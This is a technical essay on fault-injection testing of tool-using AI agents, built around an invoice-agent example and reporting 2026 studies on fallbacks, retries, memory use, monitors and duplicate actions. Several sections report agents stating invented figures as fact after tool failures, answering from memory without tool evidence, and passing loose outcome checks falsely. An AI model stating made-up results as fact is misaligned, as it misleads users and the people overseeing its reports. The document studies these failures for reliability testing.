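Running each fault set 14 times also turns the six tests on the invoice agent into 84 runs, although the tester can stop early when the result is clear. False cuts also waste more runs. Testing {B, F} took one run before and may now take 14, which strengthens the case for a composed graph.

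### Separating the fault from chance

Agents also fail when nobody injects a fault. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes a clinical agent that, on some tasks, placed a referral in four runs out of five. In the fifth run, the agent produced a malformed request and repeated the mistake when it retried. If a tester had blocked an unrelated tool in that run, the block would have looked like a confirmed cut.

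A tester therefore needs several clean runs as a baseline. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* checked whether a faulty run left the system in exactly the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a missing tool matched a clean run 39.9% of the time, a clear drop. For timeouts, renamed parameters and plausible wrong values, the rates stayed within the normal variation between runs. A tester who expected clean runs to match every time would have blamed all four faults for differences that often occur without a fault.

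*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Later agents check and explain the ranking but cannot change it, so removing one of them amounts to a placebo test. These removals still changed the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each test ran the ranking model again. The largest change came from removing the agent that writes the explanation, which appeared to improve the diagnoses. A tester can do the same check by sending some runs through the injection software without injecting a fault.

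*AgentCheck* is more optimistic. It repeated 36 scenarios with the same stored responses, got the same outcomes, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. Its other results give reason to doubt this. The weakest agent passed 77 of 120 scenarios in the main comparison, but its baseline in the experiment on fixes adds up to 72. On API errors, it passed eight of ten in the main comparison and five of ten in the baseline. Unless the settings changed, these differences are variation between runs, and they are as large as some of the apparent improvements from the fixes.

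The number of runs needed depends on how small a drop in the agent's success rate the tester wants to detect. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time without faults and 20% with them, nine runs of each kind give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the faults only lower the success rate to 70%, the same chance of detection takes about 60 runs of each kind.

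Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, used samples between these sizes. They created each fault by changing two bits in a randomly chosen weight of a model. They ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one. Each faulty run had a new random fault, so the design measures the average effect of these faults better than the effect of any single fault. They say separating the effects of faults from ordinary variation still needs more rigorous statistics.

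### Replaying the start of a run

Runs often diverge in their first steps. A tester can remove some of this variation by replaying the recorded steps up to the fault, as ReplayRCA does, and letting the agent choose freely after that. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) uses the same method to compare ways of intervening in an agent's run.

The tools must also return to the right state. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) does this for coding agents by re-executing the model's saved responses, which rebuilds the files and the conversation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) saves and restores the state of a simulator, and argues that a comparison is paired only if both branches have exactly the same past. An outside billing service can't be restored this way, but its stored responses can be used in place of live calls.

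For the invoice agent, the tester would replay the customer lookup and block the billing service from step 2. What the agent does next is still random, so the tester needs several runs from that point. The result also applies only to runs with the same beginning. If the agent sometimes starts with the warehouse, replaying a run that started with the billing service doesn't test those cases.

Repeating the continuation can't correct a faulty replay. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses branching runs to train coding agents, tested this by replacing some replayed outputs. Averaging two samples instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of performance. But according to the paper, averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. If the cache was full in the original run but is empty in every replay, for example, all the repetitions will share the same error.

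### Fixing the random choices

A stricter method also repeats the model's random choices. One way to draw a token is to add a random number to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) records these random numbers and reuses them with a changed prompt to estimate what the model would have written in the same circumstances. A tester could do the same with a changed tool result. A simpler version is to fix the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers.

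This works only if the tester controls how the model draws its tokens. The provider in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* did not fix seeds, so even runs with the same label were independent. Fixed random numbers also help less after the fault, because once the two runs contain different text, the same numbers apply to different choices and the runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the fault.

A seed also selects only one of the agent's possible runs. If the agent survives a fault 20% of the time, it will survive under about one seed in five. Repeating the test with the same seed will give the same result, so the tester still has to try many seeds.

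Setting the temperature to 0 instead of fixing a seed can change how the agent behaves. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a coding model solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If users run the agent at 1.0, tests at 0 would measure a different, weaker agent.

### When an extra fault helps

In the backup search example, an extra fault turned a failure into a success, which the formula does not allow for. The same can happen when an agent chooses its own fallbacks. Suppose the warehouse stores the correct exchange rate with each invoice. When F is down, the agent searches the web, finds an old rate and gives the wrong answer. When F and S are both down, it finds the correct rate in the warehouse and succeeds, so {F, S} is not a real cut even though {F} is.

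The order of the tests now matters. If the tester starts by blocking {F, S}, the run succeeds using C, B and W, which adds the clause (C ∨ B ∨ W). F is not in that clause, so the solver never returns F alone as a set to block, and the tester misses the failure. Starting with single faults, as FastFI does, would catch it. Because an agent that survives many faults may still fail under fewer, blocking all the usual sources at once is also a less reliable shortcut.

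Common measurements can miss faults that help an agent. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under faults by its accuracy without them, but cap the result at 1, so an agent that improved from 60% to 66% under faults would get the same score as one that stayed at 60%. Rubey and colleagues report that, in a test of harmful behaviour, faults raised the rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model and lowered it from 5.6% to 3.4% in another. The second change is small enough that it may be chance.

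Faults can also do harm without breaking the known support. The invoice agent never used the documentation page from its web search, so S is irrelevant in the formula while F works. But an error from the search might lead the agent to conclude that the network is down and give up before it asks for the exchange rate. {S} would then be a cut that the solver never finds. Blocking S alone was one of the five runs that lineage skipped compared with trying every small fault set, so a careful tester should also use some runs to block tools that are irrelevant in the formula.

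## When the agent improvises a fallback

Every fallback in the invoice example so far was a tool that the tester could name and block, but agents also find routes that nobody planned. *SING* (2026), which studies how agents search for tools, describes an agent that had to calculate the distance between two national parks in Alaska. The reference solution used a server with national park data and a server for running code, but the agent used neither. It searched a pool of 779 servers, found five other ways to look up coordinates, and tried Google Maps first. When that server turned out to be unavailable, the agent switched to OpenStreetMap, worked out the distance without a tool, and received full marks.

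A tester can find designed fallbacks by reading the code, but nobody wrote down the OpenStreetMap route. The agent found it because the server happened to be in the pool, the search returned it, and the model tried it.

The case for using lineage-driven fault injection on agents rests on an analogy. If agents survive faults through redundancy, as conventional services do, the same search should find their alternatives. For this to work, the agent's alternatives have to resemble a service's in four respects:

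- The tester can list them.
- A fault can block each of them.
- They are separate, so one can fail without the others.
- They persist from one run to the next.

The invoice task puts each of these under strain.

### Routes nobody listed

In the six-run search, blocking the billing service B and the warehouse W always defeated the agent. Suppose the agent now has a sixth tool, a command line L on a computer that also stores the company's mail. With B and W blocked, the agent searches the mail folder, finds an old copy of the invoice and reads the total from it, so {B, W} is no longer a cut. The tester adds the new support, and {B, W, L} becomes the next candidate.

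But L covers more than one route, because the agent could use the same command line to find the total in a spreadsheet or in a backup of the accounts. Blocking all of L is a much larger fault than a mail outage, and it may break parts of the task that don't involve the total. Blocking only the mail folder is more realistic, but then the tester needs a variable for every place where the total might be. Fixed queries require no more variables than there are tools, but that limit doesn't hold for a general-purpose tool.

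A confirmed cut is still useful when the formula omits a route, since the agent did fail under those faults. But the search can miss other cuts, because it only covers faults that have a variable in the formula. It can't find {B, W, mail folder} until a run has drawn the tester's attention to the mail folder. The search may also go on for a long time, because each new block can prompt the agent to look somewhere else.

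### A route that no fault can block

When the exchange-rate tool F and the web search S are both down, the agent may recall a rate from its training data. If it remembers 0.86 euros per dollar when the correct rate is 0.85, it answers 1,032 euros instead of 1,020. This answer fails an exact outcome check but passes one that allows an error of 2%.

If the check accepts it, the run adds the clause (C ∨ B), where C is the customer lookup. The clause has no variable for the remembered rate because no tool fault can remove it. {F, S} is then no longer a cut, and neither is any larger set of rate sources. The tester would conclude that the agent can't lose the exchange rate. Tool faults can't leave the agent without a rate, but the remembered one becomes more out of date every day.

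*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tests agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. One agent had to list upcoming AI conferences. When the events tool refused access, the agent answered from memory, and the language model that graded the runs gave it 9.4 out of 10. Memory helps most when the facts don't change. Under faults, the average score fell by 19% on a unit conversion task and by 97% on a task about current trends in games.

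Agents also skip their tools when nothing is wrong. The study flagged plausible answers without evidence from tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults and in 21 of 450 runs where the fault injector was present but idle. In some runs, then, the agent answers from memory without first trying the tool, so a fault in the tool has no effect.

A tester can't delete what a model knows but can write tests where that knowledge doesn't help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) sets its 1,024 test items in 16 fictional internal systems, whose contents a model couldn't have learned in training. For the invoice agent, the tester could make both F and S return an invented rate of 0.62. An answer of 744 euros would then show that the rate came from a tool, while 1,032 euros would suggest that it came from memory.

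### Two tools, one database

In the six-run search, B and W counted as separate sources because blocking one left the other working. But suppose the warehouse's copy of the invoice is a live view of the billing service's own database. Both tools would then fail if that database failed, which makes the database a cut of size one. The formula has no variable for the database, so the only cut it gives is {B, W}.

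That makes the agent look much safer than it is. If each tool is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If instead the shared database causes half of each tool's downtime, both are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A search that orders cuts by multiplying the probabilities of their faults, as Ramasubramanian's does, would rank {B, W} far too low.

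Test environments can have the same weakness. *Bench2Robust* adds five alternative tools to a simulated shop, all of which query the same data. For example, an agent can search for a product by name if the tool for product details fails. The alternatives help when a tool is broken, but not when the database itself is.

An improvised fallback is especially likely to share a dependency with the route it replaces, because nobody has checked what it depends on. Both routes use the same model and harness. Even the invoice in the mail folder probably came from the billing service, so if that service got the total wrong, the copy is wrong too.

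### Routes that come and go

Unlike a retry rule in the harness, which stays until someone changes it, a model's habit of retrying can disappear when the same error message appears in a different place. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They turned off random sampling and used software that gives identical output on every rerun, so chance does not explain the differences.

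In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases when a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, where agents normally see it. The same five models did the right thing almost every time when the failed call was deleted from the conversation and a note attached to the user's request described the error instead.

On errors that no retry can fix, Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped and told the user in 95% of cases. Deleting the failed call and putting the note in its place also cut that to 2%, even though the note told the model to stop. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and the same note followed in a new message, the model stopped every time.

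So a harness update that only rearranges messages can add or remove fallbacks without changing any tool, and so can replacing the model. A software release could make recorded supports out of date at Netflix, and for an agent that release may come from a model provider without the tester hearing about it. Each support should therefore be recorded with the versions of the model, prompt and harness that produced it.

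### How often agents switch, retry or give up

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, from October 2026, provides the most detailed count of what agents do after a fault. It used two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. Each combination ran 25 tasks three times with the injector removed, three times with it idle and three times with it active, which makes 1,350 runs. The mix of faults came from problem reports for 1,774 open-source tool servers, and 91% of it consisted of persistent faults. The table shows what the agent did next after 1,302 faulty calls:

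| Framework | Called another tool | Retried the same tool | Made no more calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Bench | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| All three | 57% | 21% | 22% |

Every row used the same models, so the framework made a large difference. In MCP-Bench, the model plans a new list of tool calls in every round and states whether to continue. In the other two, the run ends as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. MCP-Bench runs also had far more calls, so the overall figure of 57% mostly reflects MCP-Bench.

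An agent that switches tools has rarely worked out what went wrong. In the reasoning the study examined, the larger model never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. It tended to guess that its arguments were in the wrong format, then retried with a small change or moved to a similar tool. In 38 runs an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one did so 12 times.

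Switching tools could rarely have helped, because the injector picked a fault at the agent's first call and, if the fault was persistent, applied it to every later call to any tool. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but that drop mostly measures how agents cope when all their tools are broken, rather than whether they can find a substitute that works.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, 100 of each of four types. The first type has no alternative route. In the second, a step has a direct substitute, which may be a single tool. In the third, the agent has to replace one chain of tools with a different chain. The fourth combines several such choices. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test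 cases per model. The agent has up to 25 steps in each case.

In ToolMaze, the fault affects whichever tool the agent calls first in a group of alternatives. The other tools in the group work normally, so the agent has a working alternative unless the task offers none. This tests whether agents find an alternative, but not what happens when that alternative also fails. ToolMaze also lists all valid routes in advance and tells the agent not to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge, so agents choose their fallbacks during the run, but from a fixed set.

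When the prompt warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered from temporary visible faults, which a retry can fix, in 81% of cases on average. For permanent visible faults, which require another route or a clean stop, the average was 38%.

### Whether stronger models find more routes

Without the warning, the models recovered from permanent visible faults at these rates:

| Model | One step has a direct substitute | A whole chain needs replacing |
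| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 57% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45% | 16% |

An agent's general ability is a poor predictor of which routes it will find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the most tasks when there were no faults (77%), but was among the weaker models at finding a direct substitute. GPT-5.5 was good at finding direct substitutes but was the worst at replacing a chain.

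Part of the difference may be that GPT-5.5 is less willing to improvise. When the prompt warned of failures, Claude's two rates rose to 61% and 35%, but GPT-5.5's rate for replacing a chain fell from 11% to 5%. GPT-5.5 correctly stopped on 86% of the tasks that had no alternative. The prompt also tells the agent to stop if no approach can work, and GPT-5.5 may have applied that advice too readily. Each rate comes from about 100 tasks, so the fall from 11% to 5% could be chance.

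Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than success without faults. However, the models come from four developers and differ in much more than size.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* goes further, claiming in its title that scale does not make agents more fault-tolerant. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. However, the estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible. The two models also scored about the same without faults, and neither had many working substitutes available.

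*Bench2Robust* reports results for four sizes of Qwen3, and the effect of size depends on the task. On 473 retail tasks, the model with 4 billion parameters kept 35% of its fault-free success rate under faults, while the models with 8, 32 and 235 billion kept 63%, 70% and 81%. On 200 function-calling tasks, the shares were 43%, 56%, 48% and 44% in the same order, with no clear trend. Most of these faults were temporary, so the figures reflect persistence as well as rerouting. Larger models seem to cope better with some faults, but the evidence that they are better at inventing alternatives is weak.

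Some strong models tend not to improvise. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a required tool was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 said what was missing and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. A check that accepts only a finished task would count all three responses as failures, although many users would prefer any of them to a guess. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

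### Recovery written in advance

Engineers can also put recovery into the orchestrator, the part of the harness that directs the agent's steps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* tests an orchestrator that classifies each failure and looks up a response. If a tool is unavailable, the orchestrator waits and retries, substitutes an equivalent tool or plans around the missing one. If information is outdated, it fetches it again. It makes a limited number of attempts and checks the result afterwards.

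The main experiment ran 100 tasks with five recovery strategies and six fault rates, three times each. The programmed orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for planning again from the start. These averages include many runs without any fault. Among runs that had one, the differences are larger:

| Fault | Programmed recovery | Retry only | Full replanning |
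| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable tool | 75.3% | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Timeout | 79.3% | 62.9% | 52.9% |
| Malformed output | 98.2% | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| Outdated information | 100% | 73.1% | 64.6% |

Programmed recovery helped most when recovery attempts were limited. With one attempt, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retries and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, all three succeeded in more than 99% of runs.

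Retrying fixed even an unavailable tool almost two thirds of the time, because the injector made a new random draw for each attempt and the fault often disappeared by itself. The experiment also simulated the agent's decisions, so the replanning strategy involved no model that could produce a new approach. In a small test with a live model, all three strategies succeeded in all 30 of their runs. The results support matching the response to the fault, but they don't show that programmed recovery beats a capable model's improvisation.

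For the tester, the main advantage of designed fallbacks is that they are written down. The lookup table lists the faults, the responses and the number of attempts, so the tester can start with a formula for these fallbacks. The agent starts improvising when the orchestrator runs out of responses and returns the error to the model.

### Limiting the set of routes

The simplest response is to close the tool set. The tester removes the command line and other general tools, lists what remains, and forbids the agent from answering from memory. *Bench2Robust* and ToolMaze both use such lists. Telling the agent about the list can also help. In *Bench2Robust*, giving a 4-billion-parameter model a map of alternative tools and recovery rules raised its success rate under faults from 23.2% to 33.7%, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the map from that of the rules.

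Limiting the agent to a closed set of tools makes the search manageable, but the results apply only to the restricted agent. If users get the version with a command line, its fallbacks are different. A list can also be incomplete, as the reference solution for the national parks was. The agent can disobey an instruction not to answer from memory, so the tester still needs invented data to check whether it did.

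The tester can also make the underlying resource fail instead of the tool. If the tester takes the billing database offline, B and W both fail, and so does any script the agent writes to query that database, even if the tester didn't anticipate the script. This covers both the hidden dependency and many unlisted routes, so it should be the default wherever the tester controls the resource.

However, this approach needs a map of which tools use which resources, and outside services rarely publish one. Two exchange-rate services might get their figures from the same supplier without disclosing it. Copies of the data are also a problem, because the agent can still find the old invoice in the mail folder when the database is down, and it can use an exchange rate it remembers whichever resource fails.

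### Recording routes and reporting limits

The tester can also continue the usual loop and add each improvised route as a clause. This keeps the formula consistent with what the agent has done, provided the route is frequent enough to count as a support. But adding the mail folder to the formula removes {B, W} from the list of cuts, which can hide from engineers that the agent is now searching old mail for invoice totals.

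Keeping two formulas may be better, one with only the designed routes and one with every route seen so far. In the invoice task, the first has the cut {B, W} and the second has {B, W, mail folder}. The difference shows where the agent's success depends on improvisation. A company might accept such improvisation for a rough estimate but not for an invoice it is about to pay.

None of these measures restores a guarantee that the search has found every cut, but the tester can still report the search's bounds and what it found. For the invoice agent, the tester might list the versions of the model, prompt and tools, then report trying each pair of persistent faults in the listed tools 14 times and finding three cuts. Within its own limits, Molly could rule out every combination of faults, whereas a tester of agents can only report how extensive the search was and how likely it is that cuts remain.

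### Estimating the routes still unseen

Statisticians use the Good–Turing method for that last question. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed.

Suppose the tester runs the invoice agent 40 times with B blocked. The agent uses the warehouse in 24 runs and the mail folder in 11. In each of the other five, it uses a route that no other run uses, such as a spreadsheet or an accounts backup. The estimated chance that the next run will use a new route is 5/40, or 12.5%.

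To see why this works, suppose the agent uses a particular route with probability *p* in each run. The chance that the route is absent from *n* runs and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 runs is *n* + 1 times as large, because its one appearance can fall in any of those runs. Summed over all routes, this means that the chance of a new route in the next run equals the expected number of one-time routes in *n* + 1 runs, divided by *n* + 1. Counting the one-time routes in the *n* runs already made gives nearly the same answer.

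The estimate assumes that the runs are independent and that each route has the same probability every time. So the task, faults, model, prompt and tools must stay the same, and the agent must not carry notes between runs. A lineage search breaks these assumptions because it changes the faults after each run. The tester has to make the 40 runs separately from the search, either with one fixed set of faults or with sets drawn at random from a fixed mix.

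The tester also has to decide what counts as a route. In the example, the agent reached the mail folder and all five rare sources through the command line. If the tester records only which tools the agent used, those 16 runs all count as the same route, no route appears only once, and the estimate drops from 12.5% to zero. If every differently worded search counts as a new route, the estimate could be far higher. It is probably most useful to define a route by the resource the agent reached, since the tester would block that resource next.

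With only five one-time routes, the true chance of an unseen route could be anywhere from a few per cent to about 25%. Even an estimate of zero is weak evidence after 40 runs, because a route that the agent takes 5% of the time has a 13% chance of never appearing in them. The estimate also doesn't show whether an unseen route would give the right answer, since the new source could be a correct backup or last year's invoice.

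## When a run only appears to succeed

The inject-and-learn loop adds a support to the formula whenever a faulted run passes the outcome check, so if the check passes a run that actually failed, the loop adds an incorrect support.

In run 5 of the invoice search, the tester blocked the billing service B and the warehouse W, and the agent failed. Suppose the agent instead makes up a total of 1,150 dollars, converts it at the right rate and answers 977.50 euros. An exact check would reject this answer. But most real tasks have no answer key, and the tester might only check that the answer contains an amount in euros, in which case the run passes. The customer lookup C and the exchange-rate tool F both worked, so the tester adds the clause (C ∨ F), and {B, W} is no longer a cut.

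The solver now proposes {B, W, F}. The agent gets a rate from the web search S, invents the invoice total again and passes. This pass adds the clause (C ∨ S), leaving only {C} and {F, S} as cuts. The tester would report that the agent can safely lose both sources of the invoice total.

As at Netflix, a false pass does more damage than a false cut. An engineer can spot a false cut by reading its trace, but after a false pass the solver never proposes {B, W} again. Repeating the run doesn't help if the agent makes up a total nearly every time.

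The formula does contain a warning sign, because the new clause (C ∨ F) is an older one, (C ∨ B ∨ F), without B, as if the agent had never needed the billing service. Sometimes a service really is unnecessary, as the advertisement service was in the sample shop, but here the missing B means that the total has no source. B would also be missing if the agent had recalled a correct answer from memory, so the tester still has to check the answer itself.

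### Four results instead of two

A run with faults can end in at least four ways. With B and W blocked, they might look like this:

| Result | Example | Effect on the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recovery | The agent finds the invoice in the mail folder and answers 1,020 euros | Add the new support |
| Honest report of failure | The agent says that it could not get the total | Add nothing; count towards confirming the cut |
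| Degraded answer | The agent gives an estimate from earlier invoices and labels it as an estimate | Add the support only to a separate formula for partial answers |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | The agent answers 977.50 euros | Add nothing; count towards confirming the cut and mark it as dangerous |

An honest failure and a wrong answer both count against the agent, since it did not complete the task, but a wrong answer does more damage. A user who reads "977.50 euros" will probably believe it, whereas one who reads that the total is unavailable can look for it elsewhere. If blocking C leads to honest failures and blocking B and W leads to invented totals, engineers should fix the invented totals first.

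The tester has to decide how to count degraded answers before testing starts. If a labelled estimate is useful, the tester can treat it as a second outcome with its own formula, since Molly already solves a separate formula for each outcome. Putting estimates and exact totals in the same formula would make old invoices look like a full replacement for the billing service.

The tester may also want to know whether every total the agent states is correct. Like the broadcast guarantee, this property has a precondition and a postcondition. An honest failure doesn't violate it, because the agent states no total. Lineage-driven search is poorly suited to this property because an extra fault can turn a wrong answer into an honest failure.

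### How often agents make up an answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, from November 2026, measured how often agents recover, admit failure or give a wrong answer. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work with real files and databases and a local web server, so a "permission denied" message can come from the operating system itself. Every task has an alternative route to the answer. Four agents ran each of the 30 tasks three times under whichever of the nine fault types applied to it, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults. A language model then compared every final answer with the known correct one.

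| Agent's model | Correct recovery | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

The last column also includes runs that ended without an answer, and the study has no separate category for degraded answers.

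At these rates, a careless check could badly corrupt a search. If the check accepted every definite answer, about 63% of the runs would pass, and more than a quarter of those passes would be false. For Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the passes would be false.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents stated a wrong answer in 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15% when the system denied permission. They failed honestly in 78% of the permission runs. One agent received half the rows of a file and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% is probably an underestimate for incomplete data, because the injector could not degrade the result in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired.

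Agents did not usually make up answers after many failed retries. Under persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave a wrong answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents rarely repeated it, because it appeared to have worked.

Another experiment kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, 20% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit refusal. A tester who only blocks tools therefore sees the lowest of these three error rates.

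The study also tested a monitor, a second, stronger model that watches the run and can send the agent corrections. Before a final answer is accepted, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates simple sums, counts and averages. The monitor then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. The agent may revise a rejected answer once.

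With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped less with partial data, where wrong answers fell only from 38% to 32%. The rows the agent received in the revenue example do add up to 32,000, so a check against those rows finds nothing wrong. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted, because it starts supervising only after an error appears.

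An early version asked the monitoring model whether the answer was made up. The model rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so a model's unaided judgment is a poor check on outcomes. Models did much better when given the correct answer. Two models grading the same runs against the known answers agreed 94% of the time, but only 67% of the time when sorting runs into kinds of behaviour, such as retry loops.

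### Why wrong data differs from lost data

Molly's formula has variables only for lost messages and crashed machines. Both remove something from the run, and a program waiting for a message can notice that it never came. A wrong value leaves nothing missing for the program to notice. When the billing total in the earlier example is changed from 1,200 to 1,300 dollars, every call in the support still succeeds, so nothing triggers the agent's fallback to the warehouse.

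So the rule that one intact support is enough no longer holds. Blocking B is harmless because the agent turns to W, but corrupting B is a cut of size one. The tester needs a second variable for each tool, such as B*, which is true if B returns a wrong value. If the agent trusts the first total it receives, and each tool can have only one of the two faults, the part of the formula for the total becomes:

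B* ∨ (B ∧ (W ∨ W*))

The agent lacks a correct total if B returns a wrong value, or if B is down and W is either down or wrong.

An agent could query both tools and compare the totals, which would expose the error but not show which total was right. If the agent answers only when the two agree, it can't answer when either tool is unavailable. Two independent sources are enough when one is unavailable, but the agent needs a third to identify a wrong total by majority.

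Agents notice some wrong values by themselves. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detection may be general suspicion. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no clear difference.

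The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong value but never writes it, the error changes only what the agent tells the user, so a database check can pass while the agent's answer is wrong.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents. In one example, the agent must find the store with the highest revenue, and a tool returns a plausible amount attached to the wrong store. The original table still contains the correct store and amount. Errors of this kind lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks. The agents could still fall back on the correct data, but they didn't always use it.

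Software can make some silent faults visible. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that uses rules, such as that prices are positive, extracted from clean runs and public data. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result on with a warning and a list of tools that might help. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. A warning without the list brought no measurable gain.

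In the invoice example, such a warning would give the agent a reason to try the warehouse, so W could serve as a fallback for B* as well as for B. The tool in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) goes further and withholds any result that fails an exact check. The original formula can represent a withheld result, since it is much like a lost message. But these methods catch only errors that break a rule, and a wrong but ordinary invoice total might not break one. Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules flagged about 80% of silent faults on the difficult ToolMaze tasks, but only 46% of faults outside the rules' scope in a test based on production incidents.

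### When a retry pays twice

Suppose the invoice agent, which has only read data so far, must now pay the invoice, and the payment call times out. As with Xu's support ticket, retrying may repeat the action, and moving on may leave it undone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) adds a third possible mistake, in which the agent issues a refund to be safe but the payment never happened.

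A run that pays an invoice twice can easily produce a false pass, because the check finds the invoice marked as paid. The retry then enters the formula as a successful fallback.

A timeout can also mean either that the request never arrived, in which case retrying is right, or that the payment went through and only the response was lost, in which case retrying repeats the payment. Molly has separate variables for the request and the response because they are separate messages. A tester who uses a single variable for the whole call may test only the lost request, where retrying is harmless.

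Trofimov and Novikov list five other anomalies, which can occur even when the agent knows the result of every call:

| What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An effect outlasts a cancelled task | The agent cancels a trip but cannot get a refund for the flight |
| An effect happens too early | An offer letter goes out before approval, and the manager then refuses |
| An effect relies on something later withdrawn | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent has cancelled |
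| Two effects conflict | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| Someone outside the task reacts | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it |

In the flight example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels both, but the flight is non-refundable. No call returned an error before the cancellation, so a check that looks only for failed bookings would find nothing wrong.

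The agent could handle an unanswered call more safely if the tool let it check what had happened. MCP's standard annotations let a developer state that repeating a call is safe, but not how to look up its outcome or undo it. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26% had no annotations. Some tools may provide their own ways to look up or undo a call, but an agent has to learn about them tool by tool.

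In a November 2026 study, Xu measured how much such features help. The test system replayed 96 recorded model responses under ten kinds of fault, so no model made new decisions. A log at the target database, separate from the agent software's own records, showed which actions took effect.

In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler versions of the software repeated an action 117 times, while the full version never did. The full version gives every action a fixed identifier, and the target recognises repeated requests, so they have no further effect. This property is called idempotency. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed responses, each simpler version repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none.

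The full version uses identifiers to prevent duplicate actions, and it queries the target after a crash to find out whether the action took effect. When Xu turned off the query and kept the identifiers, no action took effect twice, but the software could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 tests where it crashed after the action. With the query on, it determined the outcome every time.

Some duplicates are hard to see in the final state. In the follow-up test, the simpler versions repeated every ticket update, but the second update could leave the ticket with the same value as the first. Xu's log showed the repeats because it recorded every update, not only the final value. The simpler versions repeated no changes to a case's status, because the target accepted a change only if the case still had its old status.

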